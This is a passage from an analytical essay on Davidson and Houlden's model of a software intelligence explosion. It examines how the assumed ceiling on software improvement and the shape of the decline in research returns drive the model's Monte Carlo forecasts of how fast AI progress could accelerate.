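In these figures, p is fixed at 0.3 and f at 8. When f also varies and the results are averaged over headrooms from 6 to 16 years, the chance is about 57% for three years of progress and 17% for ten, close to the published results.

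For three years of progress, the required r₀ drops only from 1.13 to 0.90 across the table's full range of headroom, and few draws fall between those values. For ten years, it drops from 2.3 to 1.5 as the headroom grows from 11 to 16 years, which nearly doubles the share of draws that qualify. Another six years of headroom adds only five percentage points. Most of the gain in Davidson's rerun therefore came from having fewer draws with too little headroom, and much less came from the very high values.

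Finnveden explained the published 20% with a similar but simpler argument. A run might need about 11 years of headroom, because the last year before the ceiling is slow. It might also need an r above about 1.5, so that progress can speed up before r falls below 1. About half of the draws meet the first condition and about 40% meet the second, which gives 20% for both. The total is right, but the two conditions aren't separate, because the r a run needs depends on its headroom. An r₀ of 1.5 is more than enough with 22 years of headroom, but far too low with exactly 11 unless f is much higher than 8.

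### The results by threshold

The table below shows the Monte Carlo results. "Enough headroom" is the share of draws in which the ceiling is far enough away for the outcome to be possible.

| Outcome | Enough headroom, range 6–16 | Chance, range 6–16 | Enough headroom, range 6–22 | Chance, range 6–22 | Chance with no ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years in one year | 100% | 57% | 100% | Little change | 62–67% |
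| 3 years in four months | 100% | 41% | 100% | Little change | About 60% |
| 10 years in one year | 60% | 18% | 75% | Up about 10 points | About 60% |
| 10 years in four months | 60% | 12% | 75% | Up about 10 points | About 60% |
| 15 years in four months | 10% | About 0% | 44% | About 10% | About 60% |

Finnveden's test covered only the one-year outcomes. The four-month figures in the last column follow from the equations, because without a ceiling, a run with r above 1 eventually becomes fast enough to fit any amount of progress into any period.

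The default range of headroom almost rules out 15 years of progress in four months before the simulation starts. Only a tenth of the draws have 15 years of headroom or more, and none has more than 16. To succeed, a run would have to cover at least 94% of its headroom in those four months, even though progress slows sharply near the ceiling. When the range extends to 22 years, the outcome is possible in 44% of draws and happens in roughly a quarter of those. The default chance of about 0% is therefore mostly a result of assuming that software can't improve by much more than 15 OOMs, and it is very weak evidence about the dynamics of an explosion.

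The chance of three years of progress in four months only partly fits the pattern. Widening the range barely changed it, but removing the ceiling raises it from 41% to about 60%, a much larger increase than for three years in one year. Three years in four months requires a pace 18 times that of software progress before full automation, and few runs start at that pace. The others have to accelerate first, and a ceiling limits how long they can do so, even if it is far beyond three years of progress. With no ceiling, every run with an r above 1 eventually reaches the required pace, even if it takes several years.

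## How the assumed decline in returns changes the effect of headroom

With the median inputs, a run in Davidson and Houlden's model still has about 60% of its headroom left after a year, so it hasn't yet reached the ceiling. Extra headroom affects such a run only by making returns (r) fall more slowly. The effect of headroom therefore depends on the assumed shape of that decline.

### Three paths to the same ceiling

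Take the median inputs again: an r of 1.2 at full automation, a p of 0.3, an f of 8 and 11 years of headroom, or 88 software doublings. The ceiling stays where it is, and r follows one of three paths:

- **Steady fall:** r drops in a straight line, as in the published model.
- **Constant returns:** r stays at 1.2 all the way to the ceiling, where progress stops at once.
- **Early fall:** r halves with every 16 doublings (two years of AI progress), however far away the ceiling is.

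The halving rate in the early fall is arbitrary. It stands for any case in which returns become poor long before software reaches its limit. The figures below are new calculations from the model's equations, except for the steady-fall results given earlier.

| | Early fall | Steady fall | Constant returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| r drops below 1 after | 4 doublings | 15 doublings | 88 doublings (the ceiling) |
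| Peak ÷ initial pace | 1.08 | 1.31 | 21 |
| Time to 3 years of AI progress | 20 months | 7.4 months | 6.1 months |
| First-year progress with 6 years of headroom | 2.6 years | 3.3 years | 6 years |
| First-year progress with 11 years of headroom | 2.6 years | 4.4 years | 11 years |
| First-year progress with 16 years of headroom | 2.6 years | 5.1 years | 16 years |

With constant returns, the run hits the ceiling after about ten and a half months, when software is doubling every 13 hours. Raising the ceiling from 11 to 16 years allows five more years of AI progress, which takes the run less than two more weeks. If returns fall early, the same change adds nothing, because the run almost stalls long before it reaches either ceiling. If returns fall steadily, the effect is in between, and ten more years of headroom add less than two years to the progress made in the first year.

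When r starts higher, the steady fall gives results closer to those of constant returns. At a starting r of 2.4, it gives 5.8, 10.1 and 14.6 years of progress in the first year for the three headrooms, compared with 6, 11 and 16 years under constant returns. The early fall gives 5.3 years in all three cases. Headroom therefore matters a lot to a forecast that combines high initial returns with a steady fall, but not to one that assumes equally high returns fall early.

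### The chance of a large explosion under each path

Finnveden ran the online version of the model with constant returns, keeping r at its starting value until software reached the ceiling. He left all the inputs at their default ranges. The chance of ten years of progress within one year rose from 18% to 33%. He pointed out that this is roughly the chance that r starts above 1 (0.6) multiplied by the chance that there are more than ten years of headroom (0.6). With constant returns, nearly every run that meets both conditions makes ten years of progress within one year.

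His run also helps separate the two effects of the ceiling. With no ceiling, the chance was about 60%. Adding a ceiling that only stops progress lowers it by about 27 percentage points, to 33%, and letting r fall steadily on the way to the ceiling lowers it by about another 15, to 18%.

| Path of r | 3 years in one | 10 years in one |
|---|---|---|
| Early fall | About 40% | 0% |
| Steady fall | 57% | 18% |
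| Constant returns | About 65% | 33% |

The 65% and the two figures for the early fall in r are rough calculations with p held at 0.3. In the early-fall case, r drops to 1/32 of its starting value over 80 doublings, so no draw from the default ranges produces ten years of progress in one year.

Changing only the assumed shape of the decline in returns moves the ten-year result between 0% and 33%, while Davidson's rerun, which added six orders of magnitude to the top of the headroom range, raised it by about 10 percentage points. The effect of that wider range also depends on the shape. With constant returns, it would raise the chance from 33% to a little over 40%, but with the early fall in returns, the chance would stay at zero.

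### Reasons to expect an early or a late fall

Davidson and Houlden warn that their assumption of a straight-line decline in returns could be wrong in either direction. They say returns could fall early because many orders of magnitude of improvement might require huge experiments that a fixed stock of chips can't run.

In his exchange with Finnveden, Davidson leaned towards r falling earlier than his model assumes. He wrote that even if r were 4 today and the limit were 15 OOMs away, r would still have a good chance of dropping below 1 after a few OOMs. His model keeps r above 1 until software is close to the limit, so he concluded that the model is too aggressive in this respect.

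How r declines greatly affects the peak pace, even when the starting returns and the ceiling are the same. Under the default rule, r would stay above 1 for about 11 of the 15 OOMs, and the pace would peak at about 23,000 times its initial value (with p at 0.3 and eight doublings per OOM). If r instead fell in a straight line from 4 to 1 over the first three OOMs, the pace would peak at about 15 times its initial value.

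Past measurements of r can't show which path is right. Davidson and Houlden started from an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision, which covers 2012 to 2022. Training efficiency doubled about every nine months in that period, a gain of about 4 OOMs, but the simulation has to extend r over another 6 to 16 OOMs. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) also says it is unclear how quickly r will fall as software approaches its limit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* makes the general point that, without strong assumptions about the shape of the growth law, returns measured over a finite range can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity, because later gains or losses can outweigh them.

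That paper also describes ways for growth to end that resemble both alternatives. In one of its equations, a damping term is negligible at first and dominates only near the plateau. With software one OOM below the plateau, the term slows accelerating growth by a tenth at most, so the result looks much like constant returns with a ceiling. But the paper also considers an AI that stalls early because of limitations in the system that started the process, or because its own size and complexity become a burden. (A minimum time for each research cycle could limit the pace too, whatever happens to r.)

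Tadepalli's model comes closest to constant returns. It assumes that the elasticities, which determine how strongly better technology feeds back into research, are the same at every level of technology. The model has no ceiling, so headroom can't affect its results. This makes it easier to study whether progress would accelerate, but leaves open how far the acceleration would go.

The straight line is a middle option between two plausible extremes, but none of this gives a strong reason to prefer it. The published 18% depends on this choice about as much as on the headroom range.

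### How headroom helped to set the starting returns

So far, the starting value of r has been independent of the ceiling. In Davidson and Houlden's estimate it isn't. Their adjustments to the computer vision figure had brought them to 1.7 before the last step. They then expected returns to worsen before full automation, because in most fields returns diminish more steeply than they have in software. To put a number on this, they used the same straight line as in the simulation:

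1. Software is about 10 OOMs from its limit.
2. If r falls from 1.7 to zero over those 10 OOMs, it loses 0.17 per OOM.
3. Software will advance by about 3 OOMs by 2030, which lowers r by about 0.5.
4. That leaves an r of about 1.2 at full automation.

A different distance in the first step would have given a different starting r. The paper doesn't generalise the calculation, but the formula follows directly:

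```
r₀  =  1.7 × (1 − 3/H)
```

H is the number of OOMs between the software of 2025, when the paper was written, and the ceiling. The simulation uses the headroom left at full automation, which is 3 OOMs smaller than H.

| H, from 2025 software | Headroom left at full automation | r₀ |
|---|---|---|
| 6 OOMs | 3 OOMs | 0.85 |
| 7.3 OOMs | 4.3 OOMs | 1.00 |
| 10 OOMs | 7 OOMs | 1.19 |
| 14 OOMs | 11 OOMs | 1.34 |
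| 16 OOMs | 13 OOMs | 1.38 |

By this formula, r₀ is above 1 only if H is more than about 7.3 OOMs. With less room than that, the progress made before full automation would already have pushed r below 1, and the explosion would slow down from its first doubling. Forethought makes the same argument in words, saying that r is more likely to be above 1 when full automation arrives if the limits are further away. It adds that earlier automation has the same effect, which in the formula would mean replacing the 3 with a smaller number.

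The table also shows that the paper's estimate of r and its simulation use different headroom. The estimate uses 10 OOMs from 2025, but the simulation's median is 11 OOMs from full automation, which is 14 from 2025. Using 14 in the formula would have raised the median r from 1.2 to 1.34. If the bounds had stayed a factor of three above and below the median, r would have started above 1 in about 63% of draws instead of 58%.

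The threshold of 7.3 OOMs depends heavily on the returns estimate of 1.7. Tadepalli estimates returns of 1.07 from recent data, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. With returns of 1.07, H would have to be about 46 OOMs for r₀ to exceed 1. The two estimates are not quite comparable, however, because Tadepalli's counts only efficiency on tasks that AI can already do, while Davidson and Houlden doubled their figure to include the value of more capable AI. With Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models, 1.89, the threshold would be 6.4 OOMs. A moderate change in measured returns can therefore determine whether any realistic amount of headroom is enough.

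### What independent draws leave out

The Monte Carlo simulation draws headroom and r separately, so a draw with very little headroom is as likely to have high returns as one with a lot. But the formula implies that r tends to be higher when there is more headroom. The 3 OOMs of progress before full automation use up a larger share of the room when the ceiling is close, so they lower r by more, while barely lowering it when the ceiling is far away.

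To see how much this changes, let the median r stay at 1.2 for 11 OOMs of headroom at full automation, and let it vary with headroom as in the formula. It is then 1.02 with 6 OOMs and 1.29 with 16. These are small shifts within a range for r that spans a factor of nine, but many draws are close to the threshold for three years of progress:

| Headroom at full automation | 3 years in one, r independent | 3 years in one, r linked | 10 years in one, r independent | 10 years in one, r linked |
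|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 OOMs | 53% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| 11 OOMs | 58% | 58% | 20% | 20% |
| 16 OOMs | 60% | 63% | 39% | 43% |

As before, f is 8 and p is 0.3. When headroom and the starting r are drawn independently, going from the lowest to the highest headroom raises the chance of three years of progress by only 7 percentage points. When they are linked, the increase is 18 points. Tests that change only the headroom therefore understate its importance for this smaller outcome, because they hold the starting r fixed when it should change with headroom.

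The link also makes extreme results more common at both ends, though it changes the average much less than the spread. More runs combine little headroom with low returns and fizzle, and more combine plentiful headroom with high returns and produce very large explosions.

Davidson and Houlden defend independent draws in an appendix, but for a different pair of inputs, r and p. Since p is λα and r is λα/β, a high λα might seem to make both high. They reply that the best evidence is about r itself, the ratio of software growth to growth in research effort. If r is 2 on that evidence, a high λα means that β must also be high, and r stays at 2. This defence is sensible for p but doesn't extend to headroom, because the evidence on r comes from past research, and using it to estimate r at full automation requires an assumption about the ceiling.

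Tadepalli's simulation shows how to keep such a link. It calculates two returns ratios, one for AI's efficiency and one for the range of tasks AI can do. The denominator of both is the growth rate of research effort. The simulation draws that rate once for both ratios, so a draw with slow growth raises them together. A version of the explosion model could likewise draw the past value of r, the total room for improvement and the progress before full automation, and then calculate the starting r from them.

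How closely the starting value of r should be tied to headroom again depends on the shape of the decline. If returns stay constant until close to the ceiling, earlier progress doesn't lower r, so the starting value is 1.7 for any headroom, and about 74% of draws start above 1. In the early-fall case, the decline isn't tied to the ceiling either, but the starting value is below 1.7.

### A simulation that starts before full automation

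One variant in the paper doesn't require guessing how much r will have fallen by the time of full automation. It starts with current AI, which speeds up software progress by only 10%. Driven by growing compute, the speed-up increases linearly over five years to a final value between 2 and 32.

Because the run starts earlier, Davidson and Houlden removed the discount from r and added 3 OOMs to the headroom:

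| | Main model | Gradual automation |
|---|---|---|
| r at the start: low, median, high | 0.4, 1.2, 3.6 | 0.57, 1.7, 5.1 |
| Headroom at the start, in years | 6, 11, 16 | 9, 14, 19 |
| 3 years of progress in one year | 56% | 59% |
| 10 years of progress in one year | 17% | 32% |
| 3 years of progress in four months | 41% | 48% |
| 10 years of progress in four months | 12% | 24% |

The chance of ten years of progress in one year nearly doubles, but the three extra years of headroom aren't the only change. The value of r also rises by 42% across its whole range, and the speed-up arrives gradually instead of all at once. Davidson and Houlden attribute the more dramatic results to the higher values of both r and headroom, and they didn't publish a run that changes only one of them.

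The main model can be used to estimate the separate effects roughly. Raising only the headroom range to 9–19 years would increase the chance of ten years of progress from 17% to about 29%. Raising only the range of r would increase it to about 26%, and raising both would increase it to a little over 40%, so the two changes appear similarly important for this outcome. The variant's result is 32%, lower than the combined estimate, so its gradual start seems to make the explosion smaller.

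Davidson confirmed in the comments that the gradual variant gives a slower takeoff than the main model when all the parameters are left unchanged. A likely reason is that the run uses up much of its headroom before AI research is fully automated. If the final speed-up is 8, the average over the five years is about 4.5, and software would double about 90 times in that period even if r stayed at 1. The median distance to the ceiling in this variant is 112 doublings, so most of the headroom would be gone by then.

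## How well the assumed headroom range is supported

Davidson and Houlden based their range of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (OOMs) on two estimates, the larger of which is mostly guesswork. A sensitivity test covers only the range it samples, so none of the published percentages applies if the real headroom is 3 or 25 OOMs.

### How the range adds up

The smaller estimate is the gap in training efficiency between the first fully automated researcher and a human learner. Davidson and Houlden assume that a brain performs 10^15 operations per second, which adds up to 10^24 operations over 30 years of learning (about a billion seconds). They also assume that a developer uses 10^28 operations to train the automated researcher, and that it then does as much research per operation as a human expert. This makes its training 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) less efficient than human learning. They widen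 the estimate to 2 to 6 OOMs because the brain and training figures are uncertain.

The larger estimate covers improvements beyond human learning. People see little data for the size of their brains, much of it is irrelevant to AI research, and most of it could be better presented. Biology also restricts how brains work, evolution probably missed better learning algorithms, some people learn far better than others, and teams have to communicate through language. Davidson and Houlden guess a range for each of these seven factors. Multiplying the low ends gives about 4 OOMs. Multiplying the high ends gives 14, which they cut to 10.

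The shortage of data accounts for 4 of the 10 OOMs between the low and high totals. The high estimate for this factor comes from a scaling law for language models, under which a model should be trained on about 20 pieces of data per parameter. A brain has perhaps 10^14 synapses and takes in about 10^9 pieces of data, at one per second. If the law applied to brains, training at that ratio would save 4 to 5 OOMs of computation, but Davidson and Houlden note that brains may follow a completely different law.

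The total gain is very unlikely to be as low as the sum of all the low ends or as high as the sum of all the high ends. If each factor varies independently and uniformly on a log scale, the gain beyond human learning averages 9 OOMs and almost always falls between 6 and 12. The simulation's range of 4 to 10 has a midpoint of 7, so cutting the top also lowered the centre by 2 OOMs. With the uncut factors, about 95% of draws would have more than 10 OOMs of total headroom, compared with 60% in the published version. By a rough calculation, the chance of ten years of progress in one year would rise from 18% to about 30%. These figures take the guesses at face value and don't correct for overlaps between factors.

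### The dispute over the guesses

In the comments under the paper on LessWrong, one reader attacked this part of the estimate. The argument has four steps:

1. Davidson and Houlden guess that better learning algorithms are worth a factor of 3 to 30, and better data quality a factor of 3 to 300.
2. Nothing in the paper rules out 300 or 3 million for the algorithms, or 3,000 for the data. Known physical limits barely constrain the guess.
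3. The ceiling depends on the product of such guesses, so the paper gives no good reason to place it 4 to 10 OOMs above human learning.
4. A 40-page paper with a Monte Carlo simulation makes the forecast look much better supported than it is, and few readers will check.

Davidson described the range of 3 to 30 as a catch-all for every other possible improvement, and called it "especially ungrounded". He included it because a reviewer had pointed out that such improvements might exist, and he didn't want to bias the estimate downward by leaving them out. He got the numbers by asking various people how much efficiency could improve beyond the brain's level, then having others review their guesses. He agreed that the true uncertainty is much larger than in his simulation, and that a wider range would put more probability on very large explosions. He also thought a week of research and expert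 interviews could improve the estimate substantially.

Davidson didn't accept that this was a flaw in the model. He argued that nobody knows where the limits are, so a good model's results should show great uncertainty about the size of the explosion, and that his four lines of code carry that uncertainty through in a simple way. Another commenter compared the exercise to calculating the area of a square to ten digits when the side is known only to within 10%. Davidson replied that he wasn't claiming that kind of precision. He said the code gives him a better idea of what his own guesses imply and lets other people try theirs.

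This is a fair defence of the model but not of the published percentages, because a Monte Carlo simulation reflects only the uncertainty in its inputs, and Davidson thinks he put in too little. When he reran the model with a higher upper bound, the chance of three years of progress in one year barely changed. But the conclusion that progress won't be 30 times faster over a whole year depends almost entirely on the upper bound of 16 OOMs.

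The critic also said that the paper contained no evidence at all about the limits. Davidson answered with five kinds of evidence about the size of an explosion:

- Returns may already be below 1 at full automation, in which case the explosion is small.
- Ten OOMs is a huge gain by historical standards, more than many technologies have ever achieved.
- The gap between the first automated researcher and human learning can be estimated.
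- Readers can trace where some of the estimates beyond human learning come from, such as the one for the brain's shortage of data.
- Experts could have failed to think of any big improvements on the brain, but they thought of several.

The point about returns affects how large an explosion could be, but not where the ceiling is. The gap to human learning covers only the first 2 to 6 OOMs. The traceable estimates and the expert guesses support the lower end of the range much better than the upper end, though even the lower end is uncertain because, as Davidson and Houlden point out, the chips will have constraints of their own, such as slow access to memory. If someone can name an improvement, there is probably some room left, but failing to think of another is weak evidence that none exists. History is therefore the main remaining argument against a very high ceiling.

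### Historical comparisons

Davidson and Houlden raise a historical argument against their own range. Epoch AI had found that the computation needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 fell by 2 OOMs in three years, and it had no examples of much larger gains, so even 6 OOMs looks large by comparison.

Finnveden pointed out that Epoch AI's record measures how much less computation a developer needs to reach a fixed capability, whereas the model's headroom is how much more capable AI could become with computation held fixed. The room for reducing training computation may be much smaller, because it eventually runs into hard limits. For example, nobody could train a human-level AI with the computation GPT-4 uses for a single pass through its network. A record of 2 OOMs for GPT-2's abilities therefore doesn't show that better software could add only 2 OOMs' worth of capability to a large training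 run. Davidson agreed that this weakened the case against a high upper bound, and said he knew of no data on capability gains at fixed computation.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* makes one such comparison, between GPT-3 and OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b. The two took about the same amount of computation to train, but gpt-oss-20b does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The improvement is equivalent to efficiency growing by a factor of 2 to 5 per year, or 1.5 to 3.5 OOMs over the roughly five years between the models. This comparison covers only one pair of models and one test, and such comparisons usually leave out the computation behind any larger model that helped produce the training data.

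A developer could measure the software gains relevant to a software-only explosion by holding training computation fixed. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the newer model, so the usual calculation gives a gain of about 3 times. But some methods work better in larger training runs, and runs can't grow much during a software explosion. The company should therefore also train a model with the 2026 methods and only 10^25 operations. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match that model, the gain at fixed computation is 2.5 times. Davidson expects the difference to be small in practice and asks companies to publish the data.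 Such data would measure past software progress but not how much room for improvement remains.

Finnveden also drew a comparison from outside AI, noting that the cost of transistors fell by about 8 OOMs between 1969 and 2005, though he admitted that the example was somewhat cherry-picked. Davidson thought it was a great example, but one that started from a technology far worse than anything evolution had produced. His estimate of 4 to 10 OOMs starts from the human brain, where the easiest gains may already be gone.

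His own comparison used Landauer's limit, the least energy that physics allows for erasing one bit of information. He estimated that a computer at that limit could do about 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, against 5 × 10^13 for the brain. This leaves almost 6 OOMs of room, and reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could go further. That figure falls within the range of 4 to 10 OOMs but hardly supports it, because Landauer's limit concerns the energy each operation takes, which depends on hardware. It has no bearing on software headroom, which is about what AI can learn from a given number of operations.

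### How fast software is improving now

The six-month doubling of training efficiency that Davidson and Houlden assumed is a factor of 4 per year, and most newer estimates are higher.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. To isolate the effect of computation, they compared models within each of three families of Meta's Llama models, because models in a family share the same training recipe but differ in how much computation went into them. They attributed any improvement that computation couldn't explain to software. On this basis, the computation needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold per year. The estimate depends heavily on which family is used, with the three giving annual reductions of 4, 5 and 20 times. The full uncertainty range is 1 to 50 times.

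MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that software efficiency grew 16 to 60 times per year for models from 2023 to 2025. It tracks the model that reached each level of capability with the least training compute, so it has the same limitation as the GPT-2 record. Anson Ho, who wrote the essay for Epoch AI, gives a best guess of 10 times per year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, but finds his own number hard to explain. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so growth of 10 times per year would make the newer model's software about a million times more efficient. The two designs don't look that different. Better training data probably accounts for much of the gain. Some of the rest may come from methods that help more as training runs grow, and those gains wouldn't continue at the same rate on a fixed stock of chips.

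The latest evidence from inside Anthropic also suggests fast progress. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. The evaluation organisation METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimates in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mainly because AI now helps with the research.

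### What a faster pace does to the unit

To check whether one OOM still equals one year of AI progress, one can use the capability scale of Ho and colleagues. On their scale, ten times as much training computation is worth about 0.39 points. The best models gained 0.35 points per year before April 2024 and 0.69 points per year after it, with a long-run trend of 0.55. Dividing each figure by 0.39 gives the number of OOMs in a year of progress:

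| Pace used to define a year of progress | OOMs per year | 6, 11 and 16 OOMs, in years | OOMs needed for ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden's assumption | 1.0 | 6, 11, 16 | 10 |
| Before April 2024 | 0.9 | 6.6, 12, 18 | 9 |
| Long-run trend | 1.4 | 4.2, 7.7, 11 | 14 |
| After April 2024 | 1.8 | 3.4, 6.2, 9.0 | 18 |

The pace before April 2024 fits Davidson and Houlden's assumption well, which makes sense because they define a year of progress by the early 2020s. With the pace since then, even the full 16 OOMs would be only nine years of progress, and ten years in one would be impossible in every draw. The simulated AI would end up just as capable as before, but each of the years used to measure it would contain more progress. Anyone who compares the published percentages with the progress of 2025 or 2026 is therefore using a larger unit than the model does. (The 0.39 is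 itself uncertain. Across the three Llama families, the long-run trend comes out at anywhere from 1.2 to 2.0 OOMs per year.)

The model also assumes that software supplied half of recent progress. Ho and colleagues estimate that software alone would add about 0.3 points per year, slightly more than half of the 0.55-point trend. *My picture of the present in AI* puts the share at perhaps 60% or 80%. The share affects how quickly a run gets through 16 OOMs, but not how many years of progress they equal. With r at exactly 1, for example, the initial speed-up needed for three years of progress in one year falls from 6 to just under 4 if software's share is 80% rather than half.

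### Why the pace doesn't reveal the ceiling

Fast progress doesn't show that the ceiling is far away. In Davidson and Houlden's model, the pace depends on returns multiplied by the growth rate of cumulative research effort. If software has used up half of its room, returns have halved, but progress continues at the same pace if that effort grows twice as fast. Companies have been hiring researchers and buying chips for experiments, and AI now supplies research labour too. Software could therefore improve faster and faster as it approaches its limit.

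A steady decline in returns would be more informative, because one could extend the trend to zero. But Davidson and Houlden expect returns to fall from 1.7 to 1.2 before full automation, a drop too small to detect with an estimate as uncertain as Tadepalli's.

Recent progress bears on one part of the range, the estimated gap of 4 OOMs between the first automated researcher and human learning. The estimate assumes a training run of 10^28 operations, but Kaplan reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26. That figure includes training after the main run, according to a clarification cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). If 10^26 operations were enough for a fully automated researcher, the gap would shrink to 2 OOMs. If nothing else changed, the whole headroom range would drop to 4 to 14 OOMs, and only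 40% of draws would have room for ten years of progress. Full automation may still take a much larger run, and Kaplan's statement doesn't rule out that Anthropic's biggest models used more than 10^26 operations.

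## Whether headroom or returns contributes more uncertainty

In Davidson and Houlden's model, the returns parameter r causes most of the uncertainty about how far the fast phase goes and about whether three years of AI progress fit into one. Fitting ten years into one requires both high returns and ample headroom, so much of the uncertainty about that outcome comes from the combination. Headroom contributes the most uncertainty only for the very largest outcomes, although Davidson and Houlden single it out as an especially uncertain input.

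### Three meanings of "dominates"

An input could dominate a forecast in any of these senses:

- **Largest swing:** moving the input from the bottom of its range to the top, with the others at their medians, changes the output more than doing the same with any other input.
- **Largest variance share:** the input accounts for more of the output's variance than any other when all of them vary at once.
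- **Greatest effect on a tail probability:** changing the input moves the chance of some extreme outcome, such as ten years of progress in one, more than changing any other input does.

The answer can differ between outputs, even within one of these senses. The table gives the swings for three outputs. They are new calculations from the model's equations, as are the other figures in this section that have no named source.

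| Input and its range | Progress in the first year | Length of the fast phase | Progress in the fast phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| r, 0.4 to 3.6 | 0.9 to 10.9 years | 0 to 2.9 months | 0 to 10.7 years |
| Initial speed-up f, 2 to 32 | 1.1 to 6.5 years | 35 to 2.2 months | 3.5 years throughout |
| Headroom, 6 to 16 years | 3.3 to 5.1 years | 5.1 to 11.7 months | 1.9 to 5.0 years |
| Parallel-labour exponent p, 0.15 to 0.6 | 4.2 to 4.4 years | 9.5 to 7.3 months | 3.5 years throughout |

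Varying returns has the largest effect on both measures of progress, but varying the initial speed-up has by far the largest effect on the length of the fast phase.

The 2.9-month swing in the first row greatly understates how much r affects the duration, because it compares only the two ends of the range. At the median r of 1.2, the fast phase lasts 8.7 months, longer than at either end.

A swing also depends on the values of the other inputs. The same change in headroom adds about three years of progress to the fast phase when r is 1.2, almost nine when r is 2.4, and none when r is below 1. The variance share avoids this problem because it averages over the other inputs.

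The ranking can be different again for tail probabilities. With the default ranges, 15 years of progress within four months almost never happens. Setting r to 3.6 in every draw can't raise the chance above 10%, because only a tenth of the draws have 15 years of headroom. Removing the ceiling without changing r raises it to about 60%. Headroom therefore matters far more than r for this outcome, even though varying r changes progress in a typical first year much more.

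### Runs with different returns and speed-ups

Davidson and Houlden plot single runs for different values of r and for speed-ups of 2, 8 and 32. They note that a higher r makes progress accelerate faster and for longer, because software gets further before r falls below 1. It also makes r fall sooner, because software approaches the ceiling faster.

The next table gives results for such runs, with half and double the median r. All have 11 years of headroom and a p of 0.3. The peak pace is a multiple of the pace of software progress under human researchers.

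| Run | Peak pace | Time to 3 years of AI progress | Progress in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.6, f = 8 | 8 | More than a decade | About 1.5 years |
| r = 1.2, f = 8 | 10 | 7.4 months | 4.4 years |
| r = 2.4, f = 8 | 440 | 3.1 months | 10.1 years |
| r = 1.2, f = 2 | 2.6 | 30 months | 1.1 years |
| r = 1.2, f = 32 | 42 | 1.9 months | 6.5 years |

Halving r increases the time needed for three years of progress from about seven months to more than a decade. Cutting f to a quarter of its value adds less than two years. A low f only slows the whole run, but a low r makes each doubling take longer than the one before, and these delays compound over 24 doublings.

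At the upper end, doubling r brings more progress in the first year than quadrupling f does. In a very fast run with r at 1.2, progress soon slows almost to a stop and stays that slow for most of the year. With a higher r, progress doesn't slow that much until software is much closer to the ceiling.

### Two conditions for ten years of progress

In Finnveden's reruns, returns and headroom limited the chance of ten years of progress in one year about equally. Fixing returns (r) at 3.6 raised that chance from 18% to about 60%, and so did removing the ceiling on software improvement. With r at 3.6, the chance of ten years of progress in four months was also about 60%. Changing only the initial speed-up moved the 18% by 5 to 10 percentage points in either direction.

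He explained that such a run needs both an r above 1 (58% of draws) and more than ten years of headroom (60%). Both conditions hold in about 35% of draws, and the slowdown before the ceiling lowers the chance to about 20%.

Setting r to 3.6 satisfies the returns condition in every draw, so the result depends only on the headroom condition. Removing the ceiling always satisfies the headroom condition, which leaves only the returns condition. The two 60% figures are close to each other because the default ranges happen to make the two conditions about equally likely.

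The published chance of this outcome is 18%. A forecaster who learned only that headroom is above ten years should raise it to 18 ÷ 0.60, or 30%, and one who learned only that r starts above 1 should raise it to about 31%. Learning that either condition fails would lower the chance to zero. A yes-or-no answer about headroom would therefore change the forecast about as much as one about returns.

This near-tie depends on the ten-year threshold. At five years, every draw has enough headroom, so the second condition rules out none of them. At fifteen, only a tenth of the draws have enough.

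### Why returns matter more for three years of progress

All draws have at least twice the headroom that three years of progress requires, so only the returns (r) and the initial speed-up (f) can make a large difference. Finnveden judged r to be somewhat more important than f. A run almost always makes three years of progress within a year if r is well above 1, and almost never does if r is well below 1. The initial speed-up matters mainly when r is close to 1.

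His reasoning probably understates the role of r. He counted three years of progress as ten doublings, which he thought gave r a decent amount of room to change the pace. In the simulation, the same progress takes 24 software doublings, and r affects the length of each one.

The next table shows how the chance of each outcome changes when one input moves from the bottom of its range to the top:

| Input | Chance of 3 years in one | Chance of 10 years in one |
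|---|---|---|
| r, 0.4 to 3.6 | 0% to 100% | 0% to 60% |
| f, 2 to 32 | About 40% to 73% in any twelve months; about 17% to 73% in the first twelve | 5 to 10 points either side of 18% |
| Headroom, 6 to 16 years | 53% to 60% | 0% to 39% |

In the row for r, the other inputs are random. Only r is random in the row for headroom and in the three-year figures for f. The ten-year figures for f are Finnveden's.

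Except where noted in the table, the chances cover any twelve-month period in a run, including one that begins well after full automation. This matters most when f is low. With f at 2, an r of about 1.5 is enough for some later year to contain three years of progress, but fitting that much into the first twelve months requires an r of about 2.5.

For three years of progress, r contributes the most uncertainty, followed by f, with headroom far behind both. For ten years of progress, headroom contributes more than f and comes much closer to r. The link between headroom and the starting value of r would raise headroom's share in the three-year outcome, but not enough to change the order.

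### How the variance splits

No one appears to have published a breakdown of how much each input contributes to the variance in Davidson and Houlden's results. In the comments, Davidson said that more sensitivity analyses of the gradual-automation variant would probably be worth doing. The breakdown can be calculated by hand for one output, the amount of progress in the fast phase.

That amount is the headroom H multiplied by x, the share of the headroom that the fast phase covers. As derived earlier, x depends only on the starting value of r, and it is zero if r starts at 1 or below. Since the model draws H and r independently, the variance of the product splits into three parts:

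```
Var(H·x)  =  E[H]² · Var(x)  +  E[x]² · Var(H)  +  Var(H) · Var(x)
              returns            headroom          interaction
```

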